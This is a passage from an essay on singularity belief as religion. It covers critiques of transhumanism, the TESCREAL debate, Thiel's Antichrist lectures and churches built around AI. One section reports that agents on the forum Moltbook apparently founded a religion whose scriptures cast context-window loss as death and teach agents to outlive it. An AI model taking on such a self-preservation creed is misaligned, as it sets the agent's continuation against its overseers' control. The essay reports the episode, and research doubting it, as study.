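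The feminist criticism is stronger. Hayles's nightmare was a culture whose members treat their bodies as "fashion accessories", and people do this in the heavens that Krüger describes, which he calls male fantasies. If Tipler's afterlife gives a man the love of a woman who did not love him, then either someone has changed her mind for her or he has a copy of her who never had a choice. Calling the body obsolete may not be much more respectful than calling it evil. Minsky thought that football and pop music wasted the brain's capacity, and religious ascetics could have shared that opinion, though they wanted to free the time for prayer.

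### Which hopes the criticism reaches

Transhumanists reply that most of them are trying to keep their bodies. Max More, the founder of the Extropians, has written that transhumanists want to choose the form their bodies take, not to do without one. Krüger partly supports this. In 2005 he separated "posthumanists", who dream of a virtual existence, from transhumanists, who focus on diets, drugs that sharpen the mind, artificial limbs and freezing the dead for later revival. He admits that the boundary between the groups is unclear, and Kurzweil is a borderline case. By his own account in *The Singularity Is Near*, he was taking 250 supplement pills a day, which suggests that he did not despise his body.

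The criticism therefore applies to uploading, most strongly when the uploader gives contempt for the body as a reason. But someone could want to be uploaded without feeling that contempt. A woman whose motor neurone disease has left her able to move only her eyes, for example, might accept Moravec's operation because she misses what her body used to do. Hayles could still warn her that the uploaded mind would be different, but would have no grounds to call her a Gnostic.

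These criticisms mostly don't apply to extending healthy life. Hayles asks people to accept that they are finite, and a person who never aged would still be finite. If accidents and infections killed one in a thousand such people each year, they would live about a thousand years on average, and all of them would eventually die. The same is true of using an AI system to find a cure for cancer. A patient who takes the drug wants her body to work, and the Christian tradition that condemned the Gnostics has run hospitals for most of its history.

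The Gnostic comparison concerns the wish to leave the body, but disability scholars also object to some plans for repairing it. The philosopher Ashley Shew, an amputee, uses "technoableism" in *Against Technoableism* (2023) for the belief that technology should eliminate disability and that disabled people are waiting for it to do so. She says many of them would rather have ramps, insurance and some say in the design of devices. Her objection applies to plans for fixing bodies as much as to plans for leaving them. It doesn't rule out curing cancer, since hardly anyone wants to keep the disease, but it does apply to anyone who promises that the singularity will fix people and hasn't first asked them what they consider broken.

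## The charge that techno-salvation serves a technological elite

Ashley Shew objects to people who plan to fix disabled bodies without asking their owners. Other critics extend the objection to almost everyone. They say that the promise of salvation by technology helps a few rich people to get their way now, whether or not it ever saves anybody. The reasoning they object to goes roughly like this:

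1. The future could hold enormous value, such as endless life and plenty for everybody.
2. Only a small group with enough money, computers and expertise can bring that future about, or stop it from going wrong.
3. Compared with that prize, any harm the group does today is small.
4. So laws, taxes and voters that hold the group back cost far more than they save.

Hardly anyone defends all four steps in a row, and the critics mostly find them one or two at a time.

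Nick Bostrom set out the arithmetic behind the third step in 2013. If a billion people could live on earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for a century, there would be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives. A project that cut the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ (100 million) lives on average. The harm from mistreating a workforce or polluting a river looks negligible by comparison.

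The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't favour any particular company. By the same calculation, a laboratory that raised the risk by an equally small amount would lose 100 million lives. Nobody can measure an effect that small or even tell whether it raises or lowers the risk. Anyone who accepts the calculation still needs a separate reason to believe that a particular group will do more good than damage.

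### Carrico, Orlowski and Hughes

The rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico spent much of the 2000s arguing with transhumanists on his blog, Amor Mundi. *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007) explains why he bothered with such a small movement. He thought futurists preferred rule by experts to democratic argument, and technical fixes to social reform, so established elites could easily borrow their ideas, sometimes in diluted form, and might well disown the originals. He compares the futurists to Ayn Rand, whose novels show the undiluted thinking behind free-market policies, even if the officials who carry out those policies have never read her.

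Carrico also sorts the futurists' promises into superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance, and suggests that they draw their appeal from God's traditional attributes of omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness, respectively. Superabundance matches perfect goodness only loosely, since a supply of free goods is not a moral quality.

The same post quotes a passage Henry Ford published in 1929, in which he wrote that machinery was doing what preaching had failed to do, and that the aeroplane, the radio and the cinema would lead to "a United States of the World". His company was making aeroplanes at the time. Ten years later the world was at war again, and aeroplanes were bombing cities. Ford may have been sincere, but his example shows that industrialists were promising salvation by their own products long before anyone talked about a singularity.

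Andrew Orlowski's remark about rich people building a lifeboat comes from a June 2010 *New York Times* article on the singularity movement. Several of the passages that Silicon Valley Watcher reproduces from it are about money. Google, whose co-founder Larry Page had helped set up Singularity University, had given it more than $250,000, and some early Google employees had given $100,000 each. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered a "Singularity or bust" scenario. Orlowski's accusation is simpler than Carrico's because it doesn't depend on the rich persuading anyone that their project serves the common good.

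In 2012 the transhumanist James Hughes asked why so many singularitarians were libertarians. He suggested that belief in the singularity suits libertarian politics because believers think technology will advance by itself, despite wars, bans and energy crises, so nobody needs to organise. In his account, they also think that governments are too slow and stupid to prevent a disaster if one is coming, and that the only people whose actions matter are the few programmers who might make the first superintelligence friendly. Hughes also thought that most singularitarians expected to be among the lucky ones rather than the left behind.

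This explains part of the attraction, but belief in inevitability doesn't have to lead to small government. Many Marxists thought communism was inevitable, and they built very large states. The belief also conflicts with the fourth step, because someone who thinks nothing can stop the singularity has no reason to worry about regulators. Hughes's explanation therefore fits Kurzweil, whose curves rise through wars and depressions, much better than an investor who campaigns against regulation.

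In Hughes's surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In 2009, by his account, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board, pushed out the left and, with Thiel's donations, came to dominate the movement. Hughes was on the losing side, so his account may be unfair to the winners. If it is broadly right, people with money chose which members would speak for the movement, while the members' own views had not changed.

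### The TESCREAL bundle

The most widely discussed version of the charge comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published the paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a hope that intelligence will spread through space), rationalism (the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking), effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics).

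The paper asks which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, investigative reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary that shares the paper's title, they find that the seven ideologies have four things in common:

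- a line of descent from the eugenics of the early twentieth century, and members who belong to several of the groups at once;
- an eschatology, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom;
- discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ;
- influence through billionaires, who between them have given tens of billions of dollars.

Gebru and Torres then argue that talk of AGI ending the world helps the companies building it, because they can present themselves as safety organisations protecting humanity while releasing unsafe products and avoiding accountability for them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute DAIR, adds that the resulting systems "centralize power".

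Gebru and Torres's most useful argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on any view of transhumanism. Drug makers can test a drug because they know which illness it is meant to treat. Nobody can draw up a full set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems with defined purposes.

The argument from transhumanism's intellectual ancestry is weaker, because knowing who first held an idea doesn't establish whom it serves now. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In the article series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) describes finding a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, for which Bostrom apologised. These facts are good evidence about Huxley and about Bostrom at 23. But Huxley's friends Haldane and Bernal were Communists, so the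 same reasoning could equally be used to show that transhumanism works against the rich.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that most of what Gebru and Torres say about millenarianism echoes theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century over determinism and Christian postmillennialism. If an idea's origins are enough to discredit it, Gebru and Torres's critique is discredited too.

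### Do these people agree with one another?

The most common complaint about the acronym is that it groups together people who disagree. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said "I've never in my life met a cosmist", although the acronym associates him with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical". Torres replied that this depends on one's point of view.

Brennan puts the complaint more carefully in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. The article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but it concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours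 should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, and says a medieval peasant would see little difference between the two parties because both believe in elections.

Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some premises as if they shared a creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space, and large funders in the movement usually divide their money between people alive now and people in the future. Those who worry about AI also don't generally act on tiny probabilities like those in Bostrom's calculation. They expect dangerous AI within decades, and Brennan says their philosophers regard arguments from minute chances of enormous gains as a paradox to solve. If AI could really kill everyone in thirty years, worrying about it requires no special theory about trillions of unborn people, so on this account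 the disagreement is mostly about facts.

Torres answers the point about disagreement by saying that family members also fight. Torres regards people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up as relatives within a secular religion. RNS (2026) reported this view after a man threw a Molotov cocktail in April at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The attack had raised tensions between the two camps.

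Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's views may be related, but the political charge is about whose interests those views serve, so the difference between them matters. If the same premises lead Yudkowsky to demand a halt and Andreessen to demand more speed, the premises alone can't explain why companies build AI. Gebru and Torres could say that warnings of doom also help companies, by making their products sound powerful. That is plausible when the warning comes from a chief executive with something to sell, but much less so when it comes from Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down the companies' research. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than to most other people.

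In a 2023 essay, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, objected from the left. They called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and defended a left-wing tradition of hoping for radical technology. *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode with both men, discusses the limits of what it calls "bourgeois futurism" and the alternatives to it. The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair, since Gebru and Torres work from published writings and reported donations, and their argument doesn't depend on anyone plotting.

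The rest of the reply is better. Hughes had complained eleven years earlier about rich libertarians taking over transhumanism, and he still objects. He wants everyone to have anti-ageing medicine, along with a guaranteed income and a shorter working week, and sees no reason to leave the technology to billionaires. This directly challenges the second step of the elite's argument. Governments paid for the eradication of smallpox, and they could pay for research on ageing too.

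### Belief first, or money first?

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the AGI race, even though many of the people working on AGI don't hold them. *TESCREAL*, a later summary by Torres, says that the race "emerged out of" the movement. Carrico claims only that powerful people find futurist ideas easy to use. The two accounts imply different timing. If Gebru and Torres are right, believers should have funded AGI before there was any money in it. If Carrico is right, the ideas should spread once there are profits to defend.

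The early years of the race to build AGI support Gebru and Torres. Thiel was the main backer of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which had no product to sell. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the London laboratory DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed crediting someone who thinks OpenAI could kill everyone, but he was in a position to know how much influence Yudkowsky had.

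Later spending is harder to explain by belief. Google's $250,000 for Singularity University was less than a ten-thousandth of the roughly $3.8 billion it spent on research and development in 2010. DAIR cites Altman's figure of $7 trillion for the cost of reaching AGI, which is far too much to raise from people who hope to be uploaded. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing power, and would want to sell more of it even if none of their directors hoped to escape death. So belief probably mattered a good deal in starting the first laboratories, and much less in paying for the data centres.

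In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, describes an "ideology of technological salvation" and asks why it appeals to billionaires in particular. He answers that it reduces every problem to a technical one, which they feel qualified to solve. It also makes the growth of their companies a moral duty and offers transcendence, including an escape from death and from the ordinary limits on what a person may do. People can sincerely believe something that also benefits them, so his explanation doesn't depend on whether the billionaires are hypocrites.

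Becker spends much of the book on the first step, the promise itself. He points out that Mars, which Elon Musk presents as a refuge for humanity, has poisonous soil, no breathable air and very little protection from radiation. By his account, the earth would have been a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Unlimited growth also runs into physical limits. If human energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the entire output of the sun in about a thousand years. Becker's remedy is political, and he wants governments to tax away the largest fortunes. Charles Stross, who helped to make the rapture of the nerds famous, had complained in *Scientific American* in 2023 that billionaires were using the threat of extinction to justify building the science fiction they grew up on.

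Andreessen seems to have taken the criticism as a compliment. Torres reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList".

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel borrows from Christianity on purpose, whereas people who make the rapture joke assume that engineers have borrowed a Christian story without noticing. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco for the ACTS 17 Collective, a group that promotes Christianity among technologists. Tickets cost $200, according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*. Thiel is a Christian and an investor who co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments, including for surveillance.

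Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which draws on recordings, reports Thiel's claim that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Many Christians instead expect the Antichrist to rule through advanced technology. Thiel expects this figure to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising people "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians 5. In his account, frightened people would accept a world government that could halt dangerous research, and the Antichrist would take it over. Thiel named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He used to fund the institute Yudkowsky heads.

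Thiel contrasts the Antichrist with the *katechon* (Greek for "restrainer"), an unnamed power in 2 Thessalonians that holds back the "man of lawlessness". He thinks the United States is the natural candidate for this role, but admits that a power strong enough to restrain the Antichrist is also strong enough to become him, which makes the United States the natural candidate for both. His list of features of an "Antichrist-like system" includes tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and he complains that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money".

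This is the fourth step of the elite's argument, put in biblical language. Ordinary opponents of regulation say that it costs too much, and their critics can dispute the figures, but linking regulation to the Antichrist leaves no room for compromise. The argument isn't all self-interest, though, because civil liberties groups also describe the danger Thiel does, a government using fear to take unlimited power. The UnPopulist objects that Thiel's own companies are helping to build such a government. Reason mentions that the columnist Ross Douthat made a similar point to Thiel, suggesting that Palantir's surveillance tools might be useful to the Antichrist.

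Thiel's theology has not impressed many specialists. The biblical passage about "peace and safety" warns of sudden destruction on the day of the Lord and doesn't mention an Antichrist. In a January 2026 talk at the Académie des sciences morales et politiques in Paris, Thiel praised the French spelling *Antéchrist* because *ante* means "before". The historian Joël Schnapp replies in *Peter Thiel et le fascisme de la fin des temps* that Isidore of Seville had already dismissed this reading as a simpleton's mistake in the seventh century.

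Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* reports that he has called Pope Leo XIV a "useful idiot" of Beijing for supporting AI regulation, and that in a July essay he suggested that the late Pope Francis could have been the Antichrist. The magazine also reports the view of David Gibson, director of a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, that beneath Thiel's Greek terms is "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview". That seems right, since the Antichrist also takes over the United Nations in the evangelical *Left Behind* novels.

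Others have gone further, presenting AI to Christians as something close to a duty. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, now works for Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. He said in 2025 that his life's mission was working on technology that would improve everyone's life and hasten the return of Christ. A postmillennialist might find this natural, but Darby's followers would not, since they think God alone sets the date.

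*A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media about Thiel's Nashville lectures, concludes that his position seems to require an open-ended commitment to "both more Christianity and more technology". It then asks why the Antichrist would want to stop research at all, since someone who wants to pass for a god, and already has machines that make him look like one, would presumably want better machines. Thiel answers that new inventions might threaten the ruler's power, and some rulers have suppressed inventions for that reason, but many others have funded them.

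### Who gets to live in the paradise?

In "The rise of end times fascism", an April 2025 essay in *The Guardian*, Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor argue that parts of the right have given up on paradise for the majority. They see the same wish behind plans for company-run private cities, luxury bunkers, settlements on Mars and heavily guarded national borders. The wish is for a chosen few to reach safety while everyone else faces the catastrophe, and they compare it with the rapture. The fascists of the 1930s promised their followers a golden age after the fighting, but Klein and Taylor find no such promise now. Their answer is *doikayt*, Yiddish for "hereness", which Jewish socialists used for their commitment to improving life where they already lived.

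This is Orlowski's lifeboat image with weapons added. It fits some behaviour better than it fits the singularity's main texts. Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only twelve days there, and later applied to build a remote lodge, which the local council refused. His reasons may have had nothing to do with surviving a collapse. Kurzweil, however, expects nearly everyone to share in the benefits of the singularity, so a critic has to decide whether to object to promising paradise to all or to keeping it for a few. A critic could support both charges by showing that the same people promise plenty in public while privately preparing for collapse, but this would require evidence about each person.

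Musk promises abundance for everyone. He has predicted that money will not matter by 2036 because AI and robots will produce so much that nobody will need to work for a living. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would become optional within ten to twenty years. That month Tesla's shareholders approved a plan that could give him shares worth about a trillion dollars if the company meets its targets over the next ten years, a period that ends around the time he predicts money will stop mattering.

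Musk explained that he worried shareholders might remove him after he had built a "robot army". He wanted enough votes at Tesla to strongly influence the company, but not so many that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane. His worry about losing control is more revealing than greed would have been. Robots could make bread and shoes almost free, but they couldn't produce more land in central Paris, so people would still need some way to decide who lives there. If robots did nearly all the work, workers could no longer strike, and everyone would depend for bread on whoever controlled the robots.

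## Churches and movements that accept the salvation reading

People who compare the singularity to a religion usually mean it as a criticism, but a few others have embraced the idea and have registered churches, written creeds and held services, mostly online. They disagree about what will save people. Some want to build a machine god and serve it, while others expect our descendants to become godlike and bring back the dead. Some believers in older faiths, above all Mormons, think God is already working through technology, and they have formed associations without leaving their churches.

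### Building a machine god

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered Way of the Future as a religious corporation in California in 2015. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* quotes its mission, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that this god would not make lightning or hurricanes, but asked "what else are you going to call" something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

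That is close to the thin definition of God with which Vinge ended his paper, and it gives nobody a reason to worship. Levandowski's reason was prudence, since he expected power to pass from people to machines and wanted the handover to be peaceful. He hinted that the machines might treat people as pets or as livestock, depending on how well people cooperated. He wanted humans to have the docility that Good had thought human survival required of the machine. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told The Revealer that he was troubled by the threat of punishment and by Levandowski's appointing himself the god's messenger.

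Tax records show that the church had no activities, assets, income or spending between 2015 and 2017. Levandowski wrote its bylaws in May 2017, the day after his employer, Uber, threatened to fire him for not cooperating in a lawsuit over files he had taken from Google. The bylaws made him leader until he resigned or died. He later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

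By then the church had closed, having formally dissolved at the end of 2020, although the news came out only in February, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). It gave its $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation. The church had held that sum since 2017, so it can't have spent much on services. In *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past*, Buck wondered whether worshipping AI was a dead end.

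Levandowski reopened the church in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. A reporter for The Revealer looked for them and found only a Reddit group, which may have no connection with Levandowski. The group posts a weekly prayer. The prayer for 9 October 2024 was a passage in which an AI calls itself "the ghost in the machine". The moderator declined an interview, saying "it tells me not to speak to the press".

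The Church of AI also plans to build its own god. taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird* describes a "cybernetic collective" that wants to create an AI agent or transhuman being to support, care for and control the community. It promises salvation through the singularity, by which it means the merging of people and machines. The members would have to write the program that controls them, so they would be choosing its opinions. The German article gives no founder, founding date or membership, and the group's mission statement doesn't show that it has a congregation.

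Some people now believe that the AI god has already arrived. The Link's *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, describes Robotheism, whose followers believe they have woken a divine consciousness inside a chatbot, which calls them "spark bearers". The article presents the followers as mentally ill and the movement as fast-growing, but an opinion piece is weak evidence for either claim. The Honest Broker's *The Ten Commandments of the New AI Religion* traces a wave of such beliefs to April 2025 and predicts an organised AI church "complete with clergy, rituals, and tithing". The writer did not yet know of one about a year after that wave, although Levandowski had registered an AI church eleven years before the article, which suggests that his church had made little impression.

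### A religion that AI agents may have invented

In January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Within two days an account there had announced a religion called Crustafarianism and its Church of Molt.

New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* describes the religion's doctrine. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent loses whatever falls outside it. The scriptures describe this loss as death. In them, a Claw reaches out of the abyss and teaches agents to moult as lobsters do, shedding what is stale and keeping what is true, which in practice means saving notes.

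The agents may not have come up with Crustafarianism themselves. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested this by looking at when accounts posted. The software behind most of the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly steadily, while human prompting disrupts the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human prompting. The account that founded the religion scored above 1.

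Li's other evidence is weaker. After a security breach closed the site for 44 hours, Crustafarianism's share of posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent, which Li attributes to its dependence on human operators. But the share would also have fallen if Crustafarianism were a joke that had run its course. Li also says in one passage that the human-prompted accounts returned first after the restart, and in another that the automatic ones did.

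Other researchers leave the question open. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports clusters of posts containing phrases such as "holy completion" and "eternal prompt", and suggests that people's prompts, the agents' influence on one another, or both could have produced them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) questions whether the agents share a belief at all or only repeat patterns from their training data, which includes many scriptures.

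*Anden i maskinen* (2026), from the Swedish news magazine Fokus, lists the Church of Molt, Way of the Future and a group called Theta Noir as movements that worship AI as a god. That description fits Way of the Future, Levandowski's church, better than the Church of Molt, whose scriptures tell agents how to survive. An agent that keeps good records in order to outlive its body has more in common with the members of Terasem.

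### Descendants who become gods

Martine Rothblatt, the founder of a satellite radio company and later a leading figure in biotechnology, started Terasem with her wife Bina. It was holding workshops by 2005. They took the idea from Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels, in which a young woman founds a religion called Earthseed. Their example is much better evidence for Geraci's claim that science fiction can spread these hopes than the reader on the WELL is, although the Rothblatts were not passive readers.

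Terasem has four tenets: life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. It calls itself a "transreligion", meaning that members can keep their existing religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Terasem Movement Transreligion*, a summary of a talk by the Rothblatts' son Gabriel, lists Terasem's rituals as uploading personal information, networking (which includes winning converts) and meditation.

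Terasem members upload without surgery, by sending written or recorded memories, thoughts and feelings to a website, where they build up over the years into a "mindfile". Terasem promises to keep the file until someone invents software that can turn it into a conscious copy of the person, perhaps with an artificial body. Members can also have their mindfiles beamed into space in case friendly aliens find them. The plan has the same weakness as Kurzweil's boxes of his father's papers, though a living member can keep adding to the file.

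In 2014 a TIME reporter visited Terasem's base in Florida, which had satellite dishes and a building for yoga and stargazing. Its pastor, Gabriel Rothblatt, a former pizza restaurant manager, was running for Congress, and a rival was telling people that he worshipped computers. Rothblatt said that the phrase "God is technological" was not meant literally. Martine Rothblatt went further, writing that God is "in-the-making" through people's efforts to make technology more powerful, more widespread and more ethical, and will be complete when everyone can enjoy technological immortality. Lori Rhodes, who helped to run the organisation, acknowledged that "some people call it the rapture of the nerds."

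Terasem still exists on a modest scale, though its website marks one of its three bodies as dissolved. The Italian physicist Giulio Prisco writes in Turing Church's *Terasem* that the group is "small but growing" and that members meet online on the tenth of each month. It also held two online conferences a year from 2020, and the latest he lists was in July 2024. New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Terasem* reports that Gabriel Rothblatt estimated Martine paid 99.5 per cent of the costs, so Terasem's future may depend on how long she wants to keep paying.

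Prisco, a former manager at the European Space Agency, joined Terasem in 2011 and also runs the Turing Church. Its name comes from the Church–Turing thesis, a principle in computing theory named after the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline* traces the church to the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which called itself "the world's first UNreligion" and held its first large meeting in 2008 inside the online game World of Warcraft. In 2010, Prisco presented the Turing Church as the order's successor, speaking by video link to a conference in Utah.

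The Turing Church has no fixed creed, clergy or worship services. Its members discuss ideas online and, according to its website, hope to "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods, and resurrect the dead". Prisco thinks that a God is emerging from the most advanced civilisations in the universe and can act at any place or time, including here and now. This would partly answer the theologians' complaint that a God whom people build cannot have existed from the beginning. But the answer rests on hope for now, because nobody knows how a being in the far future could change the present.

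Prisco doesn't mind the comparison with religion. In *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) calls his vision "essentially equivalent to religion", and on the Turing Church website he says that he stresses the parallels with traditional religions more than the differences. Vice's *The Turing Church Preaches the Religion of the Future* describes him as hoping to crowdsource a "techno-rapture". However, Singularity Weblog's *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church* describes him as a singularitarian who doesn't believe in the singularity. The Maes-Garreau point therefore doesn't apply to him, because someone who expects far-future science to resurrect him doesn't need it to arrive before he dies. He was still publishing conversations on the *Turing Church podcast* in February 2026.

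### God working through technology

Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, already believe in God and don't want to build a new one. Mormon teaching about God makes transhumanism unusually easy to accept.

Most Christians believe that God created everything out of nothing and differs in kind from all of it, so people can become more like God but can never become gods. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught in 1844 that God had once been a man and that people have to learn to be gods themselves. He also taught that God has a physical body, that spirit is a refined kind of matter, and that God organised the world from matter that already existed. On this view God and a human engineer differ enormously, but only in degree. Rick Warren's warning that the wish to become a god is Satan's oldest temptation would therefore not trouble a Mormon in the same way.

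Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the association, turns this into an argument, which The Good Men Project's *If you’re a Mormon, you should be a transhumanist* reports:

1. God wants people to use the means he has ordained to take part in his work.
2. Science and technology are among those means.
3. God's work is to help people attain godhood.
4. Godhood requires a glorified, immortal body.
5. So God wants people to use science and technology to attain godhood and an immortal body.

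A Mormon who rejects the conclusion will probably dispute the second step. She can agree that God ordained medicine for healing the sick and still think that people reach godhood through Christ, the temple ceremonies and a good life. Cannon's argument requires science to be a means to godhood, but the doctrine that people may become gods doesn't specify how they do so. The fourth step also makes uploading awkward for Mormons, since an uploaded mind has no body to glorify.

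The Mormon Transhumanist Association's creed, the *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* (2006), makes Cannon's second step an article of faith. People often recite it at the start of meetings, and every member must support it. Non-Mormons may join. Millennial Star's *The Mormon Transhumanist Association* reports that 73 per cent of members belonged to the main Mormon church and the same share believed in God. The association describes itself as "neither a religious organization nor affiliated with any religious organization", in a statement reprinted in Technoccult's *Mormon Transhumanist Association* (2011). The anthropologist Jon Bialecki has studied its members at length.

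The Christian Transhumanist Association, which Micah Redding leads, dates from the mid-2010s and could not draw on Smith's doctrine. The association affirms that God is renewing creation and that Christ calls people to share in that work, including the fight against illness and death. This is closer to the postmillennialists' hope than to Darby's, and it doesn't require anyone to become a god. The two associations and the Turing Church share some leaders, since Redding and Cannon were both editors of Prisco's website in 2019.

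The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, a monastery in Vermont, has adapted Buddhism to AI. *Silicon Valley's latest cult is a wake-up call for Christians*, a hostile opinion piece in The Blaze based on a *New Yorker* article, says that the monks want to develop an enlightened AI and save both people and machines from suffering. Levandowski's church leaves out the possibility that machines also need saving.

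### What their small numbers imply

The published figures for these groups count very different things:

| Group | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | "A couple thousand" (2023) | Levandowski's own claim |
| Way of the Future | 342 (2024) | Members of the Reddit group |
| Turing Church | 860 (2019) | Members of its Facebook group |
| Terasem | More than 32,000 (2014) | Free mindfile accounts |
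| Church of Molt | 1,061 (2026) | Adherents, according to its website |
| Church of Molt | 51 (2026) | Subscribers to its forum on Moltbook |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association | 1,268 (2026) | Members, according to Mormon Transhumanist Association's *About Us* |

Accounts are free, so many of Terasem's 32,000 may have been merely curious. Belief in powerful AI is far more common. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reports a study by the media researcher Michael Latzer in which 45 per cent of Swiss internet users said they believed in a future superintelligence. That would be around three million people, many times more than all the groups in the table could have as members.

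The low membership of these groups counts against the claim that singularity belief is already a religion for most of the people who hold it. If they wanted a creed, rituals and a congregation, more of them would presumably have joined. A critic could reply that they already have a congregation, at an AI company or on LessWrong, and don't need Levandowski's church. That may be true of some of them, but the critic would have to show that those places do for people what a church does. The existence of these churches doesn't show that, and what Levandowski worships is no evidence of what Good or Vinge believed.

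Their small size doesn't disqualify these groups as religions. "Any religion starts with just a few members," Rhodes told TIME, and the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that there were only about 1,000 Christians in the year 40. Terasem has tenets, rituals and a pastor, so it would count as a religion under most definitions. But most new religions stay small, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project warns that groups like these, run by a few people or even one, may not survive their leaders.

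The Mormon association has done better than most. It had 379 members at the end of 2013 and has more than tripled since. Its Mormon members also have a local congregation that will visit them in hospital and bury them, which the online groups can't easily provide. Transhumanism can give them new reasons for their hopes without having to replace their church.

In *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026), Shipley, a scholar of religion at Michigan State University, asks whether AI could be starting a new kind of religious movement that forms user by user. Counting congregations would miss such a movement. Shipley cites a survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under thirty, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. But a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is using it as an adviser, and she may never have heard of the singularity.

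## Fieldwork and surveys on whether transhumanist groups work as religions

Surveys and fieldwork can show what members of transhumanist groups believe and what the groups do for them, which membership figures cannot. Transhumanists have surveyed one another since the early 2000s, and a few scholars have observed them in person. The results bear on five things religions usually provide: beliefs, rituals, a community, moral demands and consolation.

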